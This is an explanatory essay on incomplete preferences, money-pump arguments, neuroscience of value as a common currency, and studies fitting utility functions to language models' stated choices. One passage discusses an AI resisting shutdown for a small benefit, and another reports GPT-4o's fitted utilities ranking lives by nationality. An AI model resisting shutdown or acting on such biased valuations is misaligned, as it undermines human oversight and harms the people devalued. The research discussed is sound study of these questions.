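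One possible explanation is that there is a correct exchange rate and the agent hasn't worked it out. It would then have reason to keep thinking, as London and Mohseni recommend when refining a value is worth the effort. But this ignorance doesn't fully explain why an extra clip makes no difference. Suppose the agent thinks an antimatter clip is worth between 1 and 3 ordinary ones, with every rate in between equally likely. The average rate is 2, so 10 antimatter clips are worth 20 ordinary ones on average. They are therefore better than 19 ordinary clips but only as good as 20, so an extra clip does make a difference.

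Even that average depends on the unit. If we count in antimatter clips, an ordinary clip is worth between a third and 1, and the average is about 0.55. The 20 ordinary clips are then worth about 11 antimatter clips, which is more than 10. To average over the possible rates, the agent first has to choose a common scale for them, which is much like the problem it started with.

John Broome thinks the explanation is vagueness. A man with thinning hair may be neither definitely bald nor definitely not bald, and counting his hairs won't settle it. Similarly, it may be indeterminate whether 20 ordinary clips are better than 10 antimatter ones.

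Broome also argues that this leaves no room for true incomparability. Suppose 10 antimatter clips were incomparable with any number of ordinary clips from about 11 to about 29. Because "better" is a vague word, the edges of this range should be blurred. Somewhere near the upper edge, it would be false that the antimatter clips are better, and neither true nor false that the ordinary clips are better. Broome claims that in such a case the ordinary clips are better. But that would make the edge sharp. Since he thinks nobody can deny that the edges are blurred, he concludes that there is no such range of incomparability.

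His claim about imbalance, known as the collapsing principle, has attracted many counterexamples. Rabinowicz (2009), in *Incommensurability and Vagueness*, also doubts his argument and offers a model that allows both vagueness and incomparability. On the other side, Espinoza (2008), in *The small improvement argument*, points out that the small improvement argument can't distinguish incomparability from vagueness, since people would hesitate over the extra clip either way.

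Chang herself argues that two things can be "on a par", a fourth way to compare besides "better", "worse" and "equally good". In her example, neither Mozart nor Michelangelo is more creative than the other, and they are too different to be equally creative, but we can still compare them. To support this, she imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly worse than the one before, from Michelangelo down to one who is clearly less creative than Mozart. Mozart is comparable with this last sculptor. She argues that a small change in a single respect can't make two comparable things incomparable, so Mozart must be comparable with every sculptor in the series, including Michelangelo.

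We can build the same series from clips. Twenty ordinary clips are clearly better than one antimatter clip. If we add antimatter clips one at a time until there are 10, Chang's principle implies that the two sides remain comparable throughout. But at some point, adding a single clip must have made the ordinary clips no longer better. If one clip can do that, one clip might also be able to make the two sides incomparable. The philosopher Luke Elson suspects that the argument is appealing because of vagueness, like the old puzzle about how many grains make a heap.

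What the agent should do next depends on which explanation is right. If it doesn't know the rate, it should investigate. If the rate is vague, it could set one, as the law sets an age of adulthood. If the options are incomparable or on a par, there may be nothing left to find out. Rabinowicz suggests that one thing is better than another when we are rationally required to prefer it, and that two things are on a par when we may rationally prefer either. For our agent, that would mean that several exchange rates are acceptable.

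### Using several utility functions

We can model such an agent with a set of utility functions instead of one. Suppose the set contains U = *m* + *k*·*a* for every *k* from 1 to 3. The agent likes X at least as much as Y when every function in the set gives X at least as high an expected utility:

X ≽ Y exactly when E[*u*(X)] ≥ E[*u*(Y)] for every *u* in the set.

If some functions rank X higher and others rank Y higher, the agent has no ranking of the two, because it ranks one option above another only when all the functions agree.

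In 1962, the economist Robert Aumann showed that expected utility theory can, under suitable conditions, do without the completeness axiom and still have one function that gives the higher number to whatever the agent prefers. But a higher number doesn't always indicate a preference, because the function also gives different numbers to options that the agent can't rank. Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok solved this problem in 2004 by using a set of utility functions. They showed that if an agent's preferences satisfy the other axioms, with a suitable form of continuity, some such set represents them exactly. Richard Bradley generalised this further to let the agent's beliefs be imprecise too, so each member of his set pairs a probability function with a measure of desirability.

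For the clips, we need to check only *k* = 1 and *k* = 3, because the value of any option changes linearly between them.

| Option | Value when *k* = 1 | Value when *k* = 3 | Compared with 10 antimatter clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 antimatter clips | 10 | 30 | the same |
| 35 ordinary clips | 35 | 35 | better |
| 20 ordinary clips | 20 | 20 | incomparable |
| 19 ordinary clips | 19 | 19 | incomparable |
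| 5 ordinary clips | 5 | 5 | worse |
| 11 antimatter clips | 11 | 33 | better |

Rabinowicz mentions that a vector, or list of numbers, might represent options that no single number can, and the two middle columns do this. Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, also suggest vectors for incomplete preferences, along with utilities that are ranges. A range loses some information here. If we knew only that 11 antimatter clips are worth 11 to 33 and 10 are worth 10 to 30, we couldn't tell that 11 are better, because the ranges overlap.

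An agent with a set of functions can still make many decisions. If an antimatter clip takes 4 units of energy and an ordinary one takes 1, a unit spent on antimatter yields at most ¾ as much value as a unit spent on ordinary clips, so ordinary clips are better according to every function. If an antimatter clip takes only 2 units, the functions rank the options differently. The economist Amartya Sen defends a common rule for such cases, which is to choose any option that isn't worse than another available one.

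Chance makes this harder. In a puzzle by Caspar Hare, two options give incomparable results however a coin lands:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First option | 20 ordinary clips | 11 antimatter clips |
| Second option | 10 antimatter clips | 19 ordinary clips |

We can't say that the first option does better on heads, or that it does better on tails. But its expected value, (20 + 11*k*)/2, is higher than the second option's, (19 + 10*k*)/2, for every *k*. The first option is therefore better according to the set, and Hare favours it too. Philosophers still disagree about whether the agent has a reason to take it, since the agent can't name a result of the coin toss that would make it the better option.

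The exact limits of the range are also suspicious. If an antimatter clip is worth from 1 to 3 ordinary ones, then 6 antimatter clips are worse than 20 ordinary ones, but 7 are incomparable with them. An agent that can't name one exact rate seems unlikely to know two exact limits. The range may still be a useful approximation, just as a single rate is for other agents.

### When one value has absolute priority

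An agent can rank everything and still lack an exchange rate. One example is the agent that violates continuity by using antimatter clips only to break ties. Philosophers call this a lexical ranking because dictionaries order words the same way, with the second letter mattering only when the first letters match. The agent with U = *m* + *a*/(*a* + 1) makes the same choices, but only when nothing is uncertain.

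In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) argues that a lexical ranking is irrational, or nearly so. Suppose a lexical agent has a thousand antimatter clips, and a trader offers it a one-in-a-billion chance of an ordinary clip in return for 999 of them. Because the agent ranks ordinary clips first, it accepts, and it would accept however small the trader made the chance. It would also give up 999 antimatter clips to remove an equally tiny risk of losing an ordinary clip.

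Gustafsson admits that this isn't quite exploitation, and that a principle against it is less certain than one against sure losses. The agent ranks each of these trades as an improvement, and will still do so afterwards. Gustafsson calls such an agent fanatical, but that doesn't make it inconsistent. A person who finds the trades absurd may have learned that they never gave ordinary clips absolute priority.

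### How to lose a clip by permitted swaps

Incomplete preferences seem to allow a sure loss. Suppose our agent, whose exchange rates run from 1 to 3 ordinary clips per antimatter clip, has 20 ordinary clips in use. Someone offers to put 10 antimatter clips to use if it gives up the 20. The 10 aren't worse, so it may accept. It may then accept an offer of 19 ordinary clips for the 10 antimatter ones. It would end up with 19 ordinary clips, though it could have kept 20 by refusing both offers. Decision theorists call such a series of trades a money pump.

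The losses can be much larger. If the agent doesn't remember its earlier swaps, it could go from 20 ordinary clips to 7 antimatter ones, then to 8 ordinary, then 3 antimatter, then 4 ordinary, then 2 antimatter, then back to 3 ordinary. It would have lost 17 clips without accepting anything it ranked as worse than what it had.

Still, nothing forces the agent to make these swaps. It could stop after the first one, and the trader would have given it 10 antimatter clips for 20 ordinary ones, which may not be what he wanted. To show that incomplete preferences are irrational, Gustafsson looks for a scheme in which the agent can't rationally avoid the loss. He uses four offers, all of which the agent knows about in advance. With clips, they could be:

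| Offer | If the agent accepts | If it refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | it leaves with 19 ordinary clips | it gets offer 2 |
| 2 | it leaves with 18 ordinary clips | it gets offer 3 |
| 3 | it leaves with 10 antimatter clips | it gets offer 4 |
| 4 | it leaves with 9 antimatter clips | it keeps its 20 ordinary clips |

The agent reasons backwards from the last offer. It might accept or refuse offer 4, since 9 antimatter clips and 20 ordinary ones are incomparable. Refusing offer 3 may therefore leave it with 9 antimatter clips instead of 10, and can't lead to anything better than 10, so it should accept offer 3 as a precaution. This means that accepting offer 2 gives it 18 ordinary clips and refusing leads to 10 antimatter ones, and it might do either. Refusing offer 1 may therefore leave it with 18 ordinary clips instead of 19, and can't lead to anything better than 19. So it should accept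 offer 1, giving up one clip to leave, although it could have kept all 20 by refusing all four offers.

The argument depends on the rule of precaution, under which an agent shouldn't continue if it might end up with something worse than it can have now and can't end up with anything better. This rule seems odd for an agent that controls its own later choices, since it could refuse offer 4 instead of paying to avoid it.

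Gustafsson defends the rule with the case of an agent that swaps 20 ordinary clips for 10 antimatter ones, then swaps those for 19 ordinary ones. He argues that the second swap can't be the mistake, because the 20 clips are gone by then and a rational choice depends only on what is still possible. So the first swap must be the mistake, even if the agent goes on to refuse the second, because whether a choice is rational can't depend on what actually happens later. He also thinks rationality can't be a matter of luck, so it doesn't help that the agent is unlikely to get these offers.

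For Gustafsson, an agent has complete preferences if it would rank any two options once it compared them. It doesn't need an opinion about every pair in advance, just as a calculator can work out any sum without storing all the answers.

### Remembering what you turned down

Thornley replies that the agent can follow a simple policy of never choosing anything worse than an option it turned down earlier. An agent that gave up 20 ordinary clips for 10 antimatter ones would then refuse to trade those for 19 ordinary clips. Refusing doesn't go against its preferences, because it doesn't prefer the 19 ordinary clips to the 10 antimatter ones.

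The policy never requires the agent to choose something it likes less, provided the agent can foresee its choices and its strict preferences are transitive. Suppose it passed up A and now has to choose between B and C. Since it foresaw this choice, it wouldn't have passed up A unless at least one of these, say C, was not worse than A. The policy rules out B only if B is worse than A. If the agent also preferred B to C, then C would be worse than A as well, which contradicts what we supposed about C.

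The policy also protects the agent from the four offers. If the agent has refused the 10 antimatter clips, it won't take 9, and if it has refused the 19 ordinary clips, it won't take 18. So after refusing offer 1, it can end up only with 20 ordinary clips, which are better than 19, or 10 antimatter clips, which are not worse than 19 ordinary ones. Under Gustafsson's own rule of precaution, the agent should now refuse offer 1.

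Gustafsson discusses a similar policy of keeping to a plan unless you prefer to abandon it. He accepts that his argument for completeness would fail if rationality required this policy, but he doesn't see how it could. By offer 4, the agent can no longer have the 10 antimatter clips, so it is unclear why having refused them should count against taking 9.

He may be right, but Thornley doesn't need the policy to be a requirement. Thornley asks whether capable artificial agents will come to have complete preferences, and an agent that can avoid losses by following a permissible policy has little reason to acquire them. The agent also doesn't need to care about the past for its own sake. It can adopt the policy because agents that follow it keep more clips.

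The policy has drawbacks. Suppose two agents have the same preferences and 10 antimatter clips each, but one gave up 20 ordinary clips for them and the other got them as a gift. If someone offers each agent 19 ordinary clips in exchange, the first must refuse and the second may accept, although they face the same choice. The first agent also has to remember what it gave up. Otherwise it could accept the offer and end up with one ordinary clip fewer than it started with.

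Hare's coin shows a less obvious limit. Suppose the agent has the first option and can swap after the coin lands. On heads, it can swap 20 ordinary clips for 10 antimatter clips, and on tails, 11 antimatter clips for 19 ordinary ones. Each swap is permissible by itself, and the agent hasn't yet turned down anything better. But if it would swap either way, it has in effect chosen the second option, which every function in its set ranks lower. To avoid this, it has to choose a plan before the toss and keep to it.

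*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen 2023) develops a rule of this kind. The agent follows a plan that is acceptable now and that wasn't earlier worse than any other plan that is acceptable now. Petersen proves that, under certain conditions, an agent that follows this rule never accepts a sure loss or misses a sure gain, even when it is uncertain about the future. The rule only breaks ties, so it never makes the agent choose something it likes less.

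Critics worry that such an agent will end up acting as if it had an exchange rate. When our agent refused to trade its 10 antimatter clips for 19 ordinary ones, it looked as if it valued each antimatter clip at 1.9 ordinary clips or more. But if it is then offered a choice between 19 more ordinary clips and 10 more antimatter ones, it may choose the ordinary clips, because the resulting collection wouldn't be worse than the 20 ordinary clips it turned down earlier. Petersen proves that the agent's preferences don't become any more complete in practice when no new options appear. When new options do appear, there is a permanent limit to how much more complete its preferences can become.

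A commenter on Petersen's post objects that the agent simply completes all its preferences at the start, when it picks a plan. Petersen's example is a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare hay with water. Once it walks towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but we haven't learned that it prefers hay. The commenter is right that the agent's later behaviour may be as predictable as if it had an exchange rate. Whether that matters depends on why someone wanted the agent to have incomplete preferences.

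Thornley wants agents to have incomplete preferences for safety reasons. If a machine is exactly indifferent between shutting down now and later, a small benefit from running longer would give it a reason to resist shutdown. If it finds the two incomparable, a small benefit need not make it prefer running longer, just as one clip didn't settle the earlier choice. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) goes further. It treats both incomplete preferences and non-Archimedean utilities, which include lexical rankings, as useful. Gustafsson regards incomplete preferences and lexical rankings as defects.

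People who change their minds about careers have other ways to answer the money-pump argument. Broome thinks it isn't irrational to end up worse off through a series of choices, as long as you disown the earlier choice when you make the later one. Chang thinks that when two options are on a par, committing to one can give you a new reason to stay with it. Gustafsson would object that if an agent has to revise its preferences to escape a money pump, the original preferences were flawed. Thornley's policy avoids this objection because the agent's preferences stay the same.

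### Does pluralism rule out a utility function?

*The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri 2026, first circulated in 2025) uses Berlin's pluralism to argue that no consistent utility function can completely represent human values. Spizzirri reasons that a utility function puts all outcomes in a single order, and pluralists deny that such an order exists. He argues more broadly against any method of aligning AI systems with human values that fixes those values in advance.

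An agent can have several basic values and still have a complete ordering of outcomes. An agent with U = *m* + 5*a* may have two, and its utility function ranks every outcome. Even if the values lack a common unit, the agent may still be able to rank every outcome. Spizzirri therefore needs some outcomes to be incomparable. He claims that some are, and that the problem isn't ignorance, because "there is no right weighting to know". But his main support is that some conflicts force us to sacrifice something important, which can also happen when we can rank the options. For example, someone may regret missing a discussion but be sure that the beach was better.

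If some outcomes *are* incomparable, the rest of the inference is sound, since a single utility function requires complete preferences. But a set of functions can represent incomparable outcomes without forcing them into an order. Spizzirri accepts that something like this is possible, and gives the example of a Pareto frontier, the set of options that can't be improved by one value without getting worse by another. This version puts no limits on the exchange rate, so it leaves 20 ordinary clips incomparable with a million antimatter ones, whereas limiting the rate to between 1 and 3 ranks the million higher.

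Spizzirri objects that this only postpones the problem, because the system still has to pick one option when it acts. It can use a hidden weighting, pick arbitrarily, or ask a human every time, which wouldn't be practical for a system that makes many decisions. He thinks a system that picks arbitrarily can no longer claim to be aligned with human values.

That last step seems unjustified. If 20 ordinary clips and 10 antimatter clips are incomparable, an agent can pick either and still act fully in line with its values. Any further reason for the choice would require the common measure that Spizzirri says doesn't exist. An arbitrary pick also doesn't have to reflect a hidden exchange rate. If an agent implicitly valued one antimatter clip at exactly two ordinary clips, adding a clip to the option it hadn't picked would make it switch, whereas an agent picking arbitrarily might not.

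His objection is stronger when a system makes many decisions that affect different people. Spizzirri describes content moderation, where freedom of expression can conflict with users' safety. If a moderator deletes one post and keeps another just like it, the author of the first has a fair complaint. The system could make the choice once and treat similar posts alike, but it would then be using something close to a weighting, even if nobody claims it is the only correct one. Somebody also has to decide which weightings belong in the set, and may need to revise them. This supports Spizzirri's wider point about values fixed in advance, but somebody would still have to choose and perhaps revise the weightings if all values were comparable.

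Tan and colleagues are more cautious, saying that utility functions neglect the *possible* incommensurability of human values. They treat vectors and partial orderings as ways to model it, and cite Thornley and Petersen in arguing that rational agents needn't maximise expected utility. Their deeper objection is that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, so even a perfect record of someone's preferences would leave out what produced them. They would train AI systems on a single learned reward only for narrow tasks and for situations where people are willing to trade their values off against one another. Applying that limit would require knowing when people make such trades and when they refuse.

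## Do people and other agents weigh unrelated goals on one scale?

Researchers have to observe people's choices to learn when people trade one value against another and when they refuse. Many have looked for a common currency, a single scale on which an agent compares everything it values. Their experiments are evidence about whether an agent needs such a scale to choose, but not about whether it should have one. That question would remain open even if every human brain turned out to use a single scale.

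Sripada (2026), in *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*, distinguishes two senses of "common currency". An agent has a *formal* common currency if its choices are consistent enough to fit a single utility function, however it makes them. It has a *mechanistic* one if it represents how good each option is as an amount on a shared scale, and these amounts cause its choices. An agent can have either without the other. A clerk who always picks the option ranked highest on a printed list chooses consistently without representing any amounts. A shopper who chooses by estimating what each option is worth in pounds, but whose estimates are unreliable, has a mechanistic currency but chooses inconsistently.

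### Monkeys choosing between juices

Experimenters infer how much a monkey values a juice from its choices. In *Neurons in Orbitofrontal Cortex Encode Economic Value*, Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2006) offered monkeys pairs of juices in varying amounts. Suppose a monkey prefers one drop of juice A to two drops of juice B, prefers four drops of B to one of A, and takes either equally often when offered one drop of A or three of B. Its exchange rate is then three drops of B to one of A.

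While the monkeys chose, the experimenters recorded single neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a part of the brain just above the eyes. Some neurons tracked the value of one of the juices offered, and others tracked the value of the juice the monkey chose. Their responses didn't depend on whether a juice appeared on the left or the right. The neurons that tracked the chosen juice's value are the best evidence for a common scale. If one drop of A is worth three drops of B to a monkey, such a neuron should respond about equally to either amount, although they differ in taste and volume.

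To infer the exchange rate from the monkey's choices, the experimenters had to assume that a single number relates the two juices. They then observed that the firing of some neurons varied with the resulting values. The experiment is also a weak test of a theory about unrelated goals, because both juices relieve thirst.

If neurons encode what a juice is worth, their response to it shouldn't depend on what else is available. A second paper by the same pair, *The representation of economic value in the orbitofrontal cortex* (2007), reports that it doesn't. In *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, Hayden and Niv (2021) cite an earlier experiment in which neurons responded weakly to a reward when the alternative was better and strongly to the same reward when the alternative was worse. They think most findings show this kind of dependence on the alternative. If a neuron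 encodes "better than the other one", its activity reflects the result of a comparison, so that activity can't be the scale on which the brain made the comparison.

Experimenters have also disrupted the area to see whether choices suffer. Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues (2020), in *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, switched off a corresponding region in mice, and the animals' exchange rates between juices became erratic. In monkeys, according to *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices*, weak electrical stimulation disrupted the comparison of values but did not change the values of the offers. But *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* found no effect from silencing a neighbouring part of the area in rats, and *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* notes that several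 other brain regions carry value signals. The mouse result doesn't settle the matter either, because a mouse might choose just as erratically if the region stored which juice was which rather than how much each was worth.

### Food, money and household goods

Studies of people cover a wider range of goods. In *Comparing Apples and Oranges* (Levy and Glimcher, 2011), people who had gone without food and water made risky choices for money, food and water. Those who were cautious with money tended to be cautious with food and water too. Brain scans showed that activity in some areas mainly tracked the value of either food or money. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, in the lower middle part of the front of the brain, tracked the value of both on what looked like one scale. The experimenters calculated these values using a model fitted to each person's choices, so they assumed a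 scale for each reward but observed the match between rewards.

Bartra, McGuire and Kable (2013), in *The valuation system*, pooled 206 imaging studies. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and part of the striatum, a structure deep in the brain, mostly rose with value, both for money and for rewards such as food. The signals for both kinds of reward are therefore in the same place, but they could still use different scales.

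McNamee, Rangel and O’Doherty (2013), in *Category-dependent and category-independent goal-value codes in human ventromedial prefrontal cortex*, tested whether the brain encodes the value of different kinds of goods in the same way, not just in the same place. They trained a program on brain activity to tell valuable items from less valuable ones within one category, such as food. If the program then succeeds with another category, such as consumer goods, the brain must represent the two kinds of value in similar ways. In one part of the medial prefrontal cortex the code didn't depend on the category, but lower down, food and consumer goods had separate codes. The brain may therefore keep specialised values as well as general ones.

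This comes closer to observing a common scale, though it still relies on the assumption that a number can express each item's value. It also doesn't give an exchange rate, because a program could recognise that a snack and a mug are both valuable without indicating how many snacks the mug is worth. *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, a review that questions the common currency, describes a more direct result, in which activity in part of the same region tracked people's exchange rate between money and attractive faces.

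### Choosing without pricing

According to *Representations of Value in the Brain*, a single scale of value is a central axiom of economic models of choice. Hayden and Niv complain that neuroscientists have also treated it as an axiom, when it is a hypothesis about the brain that could be false. They accept that the brain can work out values when it has to, but doubt that it usually does.

Someone choosing between an orange and a car needn't know what either is worth. They take the orange if they are desperately thirsty and the car if they have to get somewhere. For closer choices, people can use shortcuts. In the "priority heuristic", they compare options on one feature, such as the rent of two flats, and move on to the next feature only if the first doesn't settle the choice. They never add rent, size and location together.

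Honeybees also choose new hive sites piecemeal. Sites differ in about twenty respects that matter, but a scout checks only three or four of them, and not very accurately. Scouts then recruit other bees to the sites they found until one site wins. A biologist who counted each site's followers would find that the number rises with the site's quality and might call it a value signal, although no bee ever calculated the site's overall worth. Hayden and Niv suspect that many value signals in the brain also arise without any calculation of overall worth. Valuable things also attract more attention and provoke more vigorous movements, so a neuron involved in either would appear to track value.

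They propose a stricter test. If neurons encode amounts on a scale, they should respond to two offers of 0.1 millilitres of juice together much as they respond to a single, different offer of 0.2 millilitres. When they wrote, they knew of nobody who had run this test.

An agent can even learn to choose well without storing values. Suppose it has four buttons that deliver 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. Some learning algorithms adjust only the agent's tendency to press each button, and may finish with tendencies of 0, 0, 1 and 0. The agent then always presses the third button, and no other policy would get it more juice. But you can't tell from those four numbers that the fourth button is equally good, or that the second is better than the first.

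Hayden and Niv think people sometimes learn which option to prefer without learning how much each one is worth. In one experiment, people learned which of two options rewarded them more often, and which of two others punished them less often. When they later had to choose between the worse rewarding option and the better punishing one, they tended to pick the one that punished them. Any sensible scale of value would rank the rewarding option higher, but their choice makes sense if they had learned only to prefer the punishing option to the one it was first paired with.

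### A currency for learning

Sripada replies that even the button-pressing agent relies on a common currency while it learns. To determine which tendencies to strengthen, the algorithm has to add up the rewards that followed each action. If those rewards include both food and safety, it has to measure them on the same scale. The agent can do without this scale only when it acts.

He seems to be right about the algorithms, but a machine trained by one may not itself weigh its goals on a single scale. We could train a machine to fasten paper with a reward of *m* + 5*a*, where *m* is the number of ordinary sheets it fastens and *a* is the number of antimatter sheets. One lever fastens 10 ordinary sheets, which earns 10, and another fastens 3 antimatter sheets, which earns 15, so the machine learns to pull the second. If we then improve the first lever so that it fastens 12 sheets, the second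 still earns more, but the machine may be pulling it only out of habit. The exchange rate of 5 was part of the training, and we may no longer be able to recover it from the machine.

Sripada argues similarly about shortcuts. People have to pick a shortcut before they use it, and he cites evidence that they learn which ones are worth using by weighing accuracy against time and effort. He concedes that someone using a shortcut doesn't choose among the options directly by their value.

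He is more persuasive about inconsistent choices. Suppose people are evenly split between two job candidates, one with a pleasant personality and one who works hard. If a second pleasant candidate applies, the first pleasant candidate loses about half of their support and the hard worker keeps theirs. No fixed utility function fits this pattern. But it could arise if each person's attention drifts between personality and work, and they add up what they notice until one candidate is far enough ahead. The two pleasant candidates would gain at the same moments, so they would split the choices that personality decides. People could therefore use one scale throughout and still choose inconsistently because their attention shifts.

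A common currency in the brain doesn't guarantee consistent choices, and the success of shortcuts suggests that agents can often choose without one. Sripada treats the existence of a common currency as an empirical claim that may hold in some domains but not others.

### Refusing to name a price

Some people won't put two values on one scale even when they could. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (2000), the psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues asked people to judge Robert, an imaginary hospital administrator. In one version, Robert can spend a million dollars on a liver transplant for Johnny, a five-year-old boy, or on other hospital needs. Tetlock calls this a taboo trade-off because it sets money against something people hold sacred. In another version, Robert has one liver and must choose which of two dying boys receives it. Some participants read that he decided quickly, and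 others that he thought for a long time.

Readers thought better of Robert if he took a long time to choose between two boys, but worse of him if he took a long time to choose between Johnny and money, even if he saved Johnny.

These readers could compare a child's life with a hospital's budget, and were quite sure which should come first, but they objected to Robert's weighing them at all. Refusing to compare two options is therefore different from finding them incomparable. Someone who refuses may have no doubt about the answer, as when a person is offered a pound to give up a friend. Tetlock's experiment measured people's judgements of Robert but didn't fit a scale to them, so we can't tell from it whether the readers put a very high price on Johnny's life, gave it absolute priority over money, or had no settled view about larger sums.

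In *Sacred Bounds on Rational Resolution of Violent Conflict* (2007), Jeremy Ginges, Scott Atran and colleagues asked Israeli settlers and Palestinians about peace deals that would give up something many of them held sacred, such as land. Among those who did hold it sacred, adding money to the deal increased opposition, while a symbolic concession from the other side reduced it. This is harder to explain by saying they had set a very high price, because the money should then have brought the deal a little closer to that price.

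A defender of a single scale can reply that selling land is a different and worse outcome than giving it up for peace. That reasonably describes how people feel about a bribe, and a utility function could include it. But people who say that everything has a price usually mean that a buyer could get it by offering enough money, and under such a function no amount would buy the land.

### Exchange rates in language models

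In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked large language models, the programs behind chatbots, thousands of questions about what they prefer, to test whether the answers fit a single utility function. They wrote 500 possible outcomes, ranging from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid impact, and gave pairs of them to 23 models. Each model had to say which outcome it would prefer by answering only "A" or "B". The experimenters usually asked each question ten times and swapped the order of the options.

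They then fitted a statistical model in which the utility of each outcome varies randomly around an average μ with variance σ². The probability of picking *x* over *y* is

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*))),

where Φ turns the gap into a probability using the normal bell curve. If two outcomes have averages 1 apart and variances of ½ each, the language model should pick the better one about 84% of the time.

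The fit improved as the models got larger. The largest ones had circular preferences in fewer than 1% of the sampled sets of three outcomes, while choosing by coin toss would produce a cycle a quarter of the time. But avoiding cycles only requires a consistent ranking, which a program could achieve by always picking whichever outcome came first in the alphabet. The questions about gambles are a stronger test, because a proper scale requires the utility of a gamble to equal the average utility of its prizes. Larger models came closer to meeting this requirement.

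The format also builds in an assumption, because a model that may answer only "A" or "B" can't decline to compare. Here is what GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, picked when the experimenters set a car against various sums of money:

| Money offered | Pick when the money is option A | Pick when the car is option A |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | car | car |
| $3,000 | money | car |
| $10,000 | money | money |

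When choosing between $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o picked whichever was listed first. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as indifference, and averaging the two orders helps their fitted function predict other choices. But the answers would look the same if GPT-4o had no ranking of the two options. A small improvement would distinguish these cases too. If the model is indifferent at $3,000, it should pick the money in both orders at $3,100. If it still picks the first option at $4,000 and $5,000, it doesn't seem to be indifferent. The fitted function records an even split in either case. It is built on the assumption that the ranking has no gaps, so it can't reveal any.

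Mazeika and colleagues also computed exchange rates between goods. For each good, they fitted a utility curve U(N) = *c* ln N + *d*, where N is the quantity and *c* and *d* are constants for that good, and then looked for quantities of two goods with equal utility. In GPT-4o's fitted utilities, one Japanese life was worth roughly ten American lives, though the model may deny any such preference when someone asks it directly.

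A single rate like this can mislead because the rate can change with quantity. If the curve for one good is ln N + ln 10 and the curve for another is 1.5 ln N, one unit of the first is worth about 4.6 units of the second, but 100 units of the first are worth 100 of the second. The rate is the same at every quantity only if the two curves have the same *c*.

### Do the answers survive a change of wording?

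Mazeika and colleagues checked whether their results depended on how they asked the question. They translated it into six other languages, added typing errors, renamed the options and placed it among pages of software code. The utilities of GPT-4o and its smaller version hardly changed.

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) finds that several rankings predict a model's preferences better than one does. It tests a range of open-weight models on comparisons of jokes, people in danger, the populations of places and the half-lives of substances, with each pair presented in four wordings and both orders. If a model's answers come from several rankings, pooling them can produce a cycle that none of the rankings contains. Suppose one wording leads a model to rank a kayak above a horse and a horse above a parrot, a second gives horse, parrot, kayak, and a third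 gives parrot, kayak, horse. In the pooled answers, the kayak beats the horse, the horse beats the parrot, and the parrot beats the kayak, each two times in three. The low rate of cycles in *Utility Engineering* suggests that disagreements this severe between rankings are rare there. Milder ones would produce no cycles, and averaging could hide them.

Asking for amounts instead of choices seems to bring out more inconsistency. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) gave six language models a description of what a person wants and asked for numbers, such as how much that person would pay for a particular flight, flat or hotel room. Even the utility function that best fit the answers left large inconsistencies. These were the models' estimates of somebody else's preferences, so they don't contradict the rankings that Mazeika and colleagues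 found. But software that uses such estimates to act for a person relies on numbers that don't fit a single consistent scale.

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the forced-choice method with seven newer models and four kinds of outcome. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices that the experimenters had held back, ranging from 92.1% for policies to 98.6% for religions. However, the experimenters fitted each kind of outcome separately, so these figures support a scale within each kind, such as animals or policies, but not a single scale across kinds. *Utility Engineering* is a better test of unrelated goods because it put outcomes as different as kayaks and asteroids on a single list.

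The newer paper then used the fitted rankings in experiments on behaviour, and according to its title, the preferences did not become incentives. *Utility Engineering* had given more reason for optimism, because its largest models picked their highest-utility option in over 60% of questions they could answer freely. It had also shown that a simple program could predict a model's utilities from its internal activity. Hayden and Niv's warning about neurons applies here too, since such a program could succeed by detecting something that is only correlated with utility, such as how cheerful an outcome sounds. If offering a model an outcome it ranks highly doesn't change what it does, its utility function summarises its answers to a questionnaire, and we have little reason to think the function also guides the model's actions.
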